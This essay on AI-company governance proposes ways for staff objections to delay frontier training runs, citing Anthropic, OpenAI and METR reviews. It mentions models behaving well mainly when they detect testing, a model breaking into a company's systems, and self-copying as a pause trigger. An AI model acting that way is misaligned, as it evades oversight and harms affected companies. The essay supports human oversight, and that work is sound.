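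In September 2024, OpenAI announced that its Safety and Security Committee could delay a release until safety concerns were resolved. The announcement did not mention a power to delay training. Sam Altman had sat on the committee when OpenAI set it up that May, but he left in September.

Anthropic's staff can anonymously tell the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the company's safety framework, that the company may be breaching the framework. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) noted that an earlier version of this procedure did not cover other kinds of wrongdoing, which Anthropic handles under separate policies. In February 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report and let staff ask informally whether something might be a breach. A researcher who thinks the company is following the framework but going too fast still has no breach to report under this procedure.

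Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to choose a majority of its directors, so the trustees could in principle appoint a board that would slow the company down. Since April they have also been able to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. But when Anthropic first described the Trust in 2023, it said that a large enough majority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

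Under Google DeepMind's 2025 safety framework, bodies such as the AGI Safety Council and the Responsibility and Safety Council review the company's plan when a model reaches an alert threshold for a dangerous capability. It is unclear from public documents whether an ordinary employee can raise an objection with either council.

### Making executives answer

The simplest reform is to require executives to answer written objections from staff. For example, any 20 employees could object to a planned training run, and the executive responsible would have to give written reasons for the decision within ten business days. The reform would not cost much, and an executive who has to explain a weak decision might change it.

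Executives could also satisfy such a rule with a polite letter that changes nothing, as the State Department often seems to have done with its diplomats. A better rule would require the reply to include a prediction. An executive might write that the new model will exceed its instructions in fewer than one in 1,000 tasks. If the actual rate is one in 50, the board will know whose judgement was better, and the objectors will have evidence to use against the next run.

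Staff could also comment on risk reports before the company finishes them. Anthropic publishes these reports to explain how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. It has already released one, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), with a review by two other employees, one of them Evan Hubinger. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists a review by Claude, so a few pages from sceptical staff would fit the format.

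Comments can change a report if they come early enough. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it expected the company to revise the public version and prepared an updated review to match. But risk reports largely concern models that already exist. Someone who objects to training the next model needs a chance to comment before training starts, when the company may have little to report except a forecast.

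An outside firm could confidentially poll all technical staff on whether the company should start a particular training run on the planned date, and show the results to the board. Directors now learn mainly about people who are willing to complain, so a poll would help them learn what quieter staff think. It could also test Samuel Marks's impression that senior employees are more worried than junior ones.

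The wording of a staff poll on pace would matter a great deal, because "Are you worried about AI?" might get a yes from nearly everyone, including people who want to go faster. METR's May review recommended larger and better-framed staff surveys on how far AI was automating research, and a poll on pace would need the same care. The board should also see results by type of job. If 300 people objected in a company of 4,000, they would be only 7.5% of the staff, but it would be alarming if they included 60 of the 80 people who test models for dangerous behaviour.

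A poll might make staff feel better without affecting the decision, as the survey at Shahi Exports did. It might also show that most employees want to speed up development. Supporters of a pause should be prepared to accept that result if they want the board to take a majority for slowing down seriously.

### Going over managers' heads

A poll can show directors how many staff disagree, but someone also has to explain the technical argument. A Right to Warn, signed by current and former employees in 2024, proposed what AI News called a "verifiably anonymous process" for taking concerns to boards, regulators and independent experts. At OpenAI, Compliance decides which safety concerns reach the board's committee. A direct route would take that decision away from people who work for the chief executive.

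Directors have limited time, and most can't judge a dispute about training methods. If they ask the chief scientist to explain an objection, they may hear only the case against it. They could instead guarantee a meeting on any objection signed by, say, 25 employees, and hear both sides together. The rule should explicitly permit staff to contact directors. Leopold Aschenbrenner said OpenAI had told him that sending directors a security memo was a major reason for his dismissal.

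An outside evaluator has more time and expertise than a director. How much it would help objectors depends on what it can see and publish. METR's recent work at Anthropic provides two quite different examples.

In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal report, so they had no independent way to find any alarming test Anthropic had left out. Anthropic could also have blocked publication or removed passages, although it did neither.

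Even this limited access was useful. The reviewers thought the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that the company left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have concluded.

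For a second assessment, published in November, Anthropic gave METR extensive private data about how much AI was speeding up its research. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Although METR could share its main conclusions and describe what kind of evidence was missing, readers couldn't check those conclusions.

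Anthropic has since widened this access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would work with access much like an employee's. The team has six people, with company laptops and desks, according to *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what the team publishes, and can remove only information in categories fixed beforehand, such as customers' data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

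Anthropic also encourages its staff to talk to the team as they would to colleagues who work on these risks, so a worried researcher there now has an approved way to share confidential information with an outsider. Tomek Korbak said OpenAI had fired him over how he communicated with the same organization.

Inviting outsiders to review records can reveal problems before the reviewers have read anything. In August, while collecting records of its models' tests to share with METR, Anthropic found some that an earlier search had missed. Those records led to a fourth case of a model breaking into a real company's systems, Anthropic reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

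Critics think none of this amounts to control. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants. Gyges also pointed to friendships between METR's people and staff at AI companies, some of whom work in the same building. An accountant with such close ties to a company might not be allowed to audit it.

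As Gyges points out, METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but it can inform people who might, including directors, trustees and legislators. For this to help a dissenter, the evaluator would need to report every serious objection it receives to the board, and the company would need to give up its power to end the arrangement during a dispute.

### Thresholds and the power to stop

A company can also decide in advance what would make it pause. It might promise to stop training if a model copies itself to an outside computer in more than one test out of 100. Staff who object can then argue about a test result instead of the company's whole strategy. People are also likely to choose a stricter limit before they have spent billions of dollars on a model than afterwards.

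Companies have often changed these commitments when keeping them became inconvenient. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed a security standard eight days before putting it into effect, so that the company no longer had to protect its models from sophisticated insiders. In February 2026, it dropped its pledge to halt. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had reserved the right to adjust its own requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without similar safeguards.

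*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei defends the changes to Anthropic's framework as necessary for flexibility. He also argues that Anthropic can raise industry standards far more effectively if it stays at the frontier. This has some merit, since a company that wrote its rules in 2023 could hardly have foreseen the models of 2026. But a leading company could use the same argument to excuse dropping almost any threshold it was about to cross.

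It can also be hard to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February, Anthropic admitted that ruling out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated AI research required judgements that were "more subjective than we would like". METR later agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but wrote in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. At present, Anthropic settles such disagreements itself.

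Two changes would make thresholds harder to evade. An outside evaluator could decide whether a model has crossed one, and any loosening of the rules could apply only to models that the company starts training at least six months later. Anthropic could try both soon, because it is preparing a policy on how fast AI development should proceed, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

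A safety officer with the authority to pause a training run could respond to dangers that nobody foresaw when setting the organization's safety thresholds. The pause would last for a limited time, perhaps 30 days, and only the board could lift it earlier, so executives who wanted to continue would have to persuade the directors.

A safety officer who reports to the chief executive may never use the power to stop a training run, and may also have a second job that conflicts with the safety role. In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan its Responsible Scaling Officer while he was also chief science officer, a job that made him partly responsible for the research the framework was supposed to restrain. An officer would be more independent if they had no other role, served a fixed term and could be dismissed only by the board. Even then, anyone who stopped a run worth billions of dollars on a mistaken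 alarm might not be allowed to do so again.

### Staff on the board

Employees could elect some of the directors. In Germany, workers' representatives fill half the seats on the supervisory boards of companies with more than 2,000 employees, but shareholders effectively choose the chair, who can break a tie. A staff director at an AI company would see the training plans, have a vote and be able to question executives in private.

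If staff elected a board director, they would choose someone who shares the majority's views, and most staff own equity in the company. In November 2023, most of OpenAI's employees demanded Sam Altman's return, and a staff director would almost certainly have voted with them. This design is therefore better at representing employees than at slowing development. Letting safety staff elect their own director might help a worried minority, but other departments could then reasonably ask for one too.

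### Making one company's pause less expensive

The reforms so far leave the company with the same reason to refuse to pause: its rivals will carry on. Suppose a three-month pause would cost a company $10 billion, including $7 billion in business lost to rivals. If the rivals agreed to pause too, the loss would fall to about $3 billion, and an objection too weak to justify losing $10 billion might be strong enough to justify losing $3 billion.

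Companies could agree to this in several ways. Each might promise to match a rival's pause for up to a month if an outside evaluator confirmed the reason for it. Rivals could also shorten the pause by sharing the safeguard the pausing company was waiting for. OpenAI went further in its 2018 charter, promising to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. OpenAI has never said that a rival met this condition. The shared limits on capability that Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in November would have a similar effect if other companies accepted them.

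Agreements between companies to pause could break antitrust law, which restricts competitors from agreeing to sell less or delay products. Companies would probably need the government's permission, or a law that exempts genuine safety measures. A company could also announce a pause and secretly keep training while its rivals stopped, so the agreement would depend on the inspection tools that the signers of Pacing the Frontier wanted.

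| Design | Can one company adopt it alone? | Does the run wait? | Who can still say no? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to answer | Yes | No | The executive who replies |
| Staff comment on risk reports | Yes | No | The report's authors |
| Confidential polls | Yes | No | The board |
| Direct route to directors | Yes | Only if they order it | The board |
| Direct route to an outside evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator agrees | No | Executives and the board |
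| Thresholds set in advance | Yes, but rivals may not follow | Yes, once a model crosses one | Whoever judges the test or can change the rule |
| Stop authority for a safety officer | Yes | Yes, for a limited time | The officer, then the board |
| Elected staff directors | Yes, with shareholders' consent | No | The other directors |
| Agreements between companies | No | Yes, if the conditions are met | Any company that refuses to join |

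### Forty researchers object to a training run

Suppose an AI company with 400 researchers plans to begin its largest training run on March 1. On February 1, 40 of them object in writing. They say recent models behave well mainly when they detect that they are being tested, and that the company has no test that avoids this problem. They want an eight-week delay to build one.

*Under today's procedures*, the forty start with their team leaders, who can't change the date. If the company has a policy like OpenAI's, they then write to Compliance. Compliance finds that the right people made the decision with enough information, because the chief executive and chief scientist knew about the weak tests when they chose the date. It tells the forty that the review is over, possibly after the run has begun, and the objection ends there. Under a procedure like Anthropic's, the objection might end earlier,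 because the company hasn't broken its framework, which doesn't require the missing test. The forty can still resign or go public.

*Under a duty to answer*, the head of research has to reply in writing by February 15, with a copy to the board. The head accepts that the tests are weak and promises a better one by late March, but refuses to delay the run because a rival is expected to finish a similar model in May. The head also predicts that the new model will recognize fewer than a fifth of its tests. The objection ends there, and the run starts on time. If the finished model recognizes half of its tests, the researchers will be in a much better position next time, though that may be little comfort if they were right about this model.

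*Under a duty to answer combined with stop authority*, the safety officer reads both documents and decides on February 20 to hold the run for up to 30 days. The executives ask the board's safety committee to lift the hold. The directors on the committee hear from the head of research and two of the forty, then vote to let the run begin on March 22, but the team must stop a third of the way through and use the new test before continuing. The researchers have won a delay of three weeks instead of eight, and a check that the company hadn't planned.

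The committee could have lifted the hold on the first day. The run would then have started on March 1, as it did under the duty to answer alone, but directors would have had to take responsibility for the decision. The committee would probably have lifted the hold if the researchers had written that nobody should build superintelligence, because waiting 30 days could not have resolved that objection.

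### Arguments against giving dissenters more power

The forty researchers who objected, a tenth of the total, can't stop the run themselves. They have to convince the officer, and the board can overrule both. These checks reduce the risk of a minority running the company, which matters because the other 360 may have thought carefully and disagreed. The forty would still gain some bargaining power, since executives might make concessions to avoid a hold. Allowing only one hold per run would limit that power.

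One risk is that written objections will leak. A detailed account of an unreleased model's weaknesses would interest rivals, hackers and, at a listed company, investors. The company could keep technical details in a separate document that only the officer, the directors and the evaluator may read. It shouldn't simply forbid staff to discuss the matter, because confidentiality rules are easy to use against employees whom managers find troublesome. Staff also have more reason to talk to a journalist if they have no effective way to object internally.

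*Delay helps less careful rivals.* If the company is three months ahead, a three-week hold uses up almost a quarter of its lead, and four such holds would nearly eliminate it. This is a serious objection to frequent holds, but a weaker one to a single hold. Anthropic chose to postpone its next model by six weeks. Amodei has said he may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress on safety and security by January, as Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

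OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so the law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's stated public purpose. A board that considered the evidence and approved a short delay would be hard to sue successfully. Investors don't always object to a delay either. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its delay. A one-day rise doesn't show that investors would welcome a year's halt, which a board would find much harder to justify.

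*The dissenters may be wrong.* Suppose the three-week hold costs $5 million a day in idle chips, or $105 million in total, and the new test would prevent $1 billion of damage if the researchers are right. The hold is then worthwhile if the chance that they are right is above about 10%, so the officer can be useful even when wrong most of the time.

This calculation becomes dangerous when the possible damage is human extinction, because the loss would be so large that even a one-in-a-million chance could justify one hold after another. Besides an estimate of the stakes, the officer therefore needs a standard of evidence that requires, for example, a failed test or a safeguard that doesn't work.

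Some dissenters will think the company is too slow. They should have the same right to get a written answer and to argue before the board that a hold is delaying something valuable, such as a model that could help find new medicines. But stop authority can only slow a company down, so anyone who believes delay is the greater danger has good reason to oppose it.
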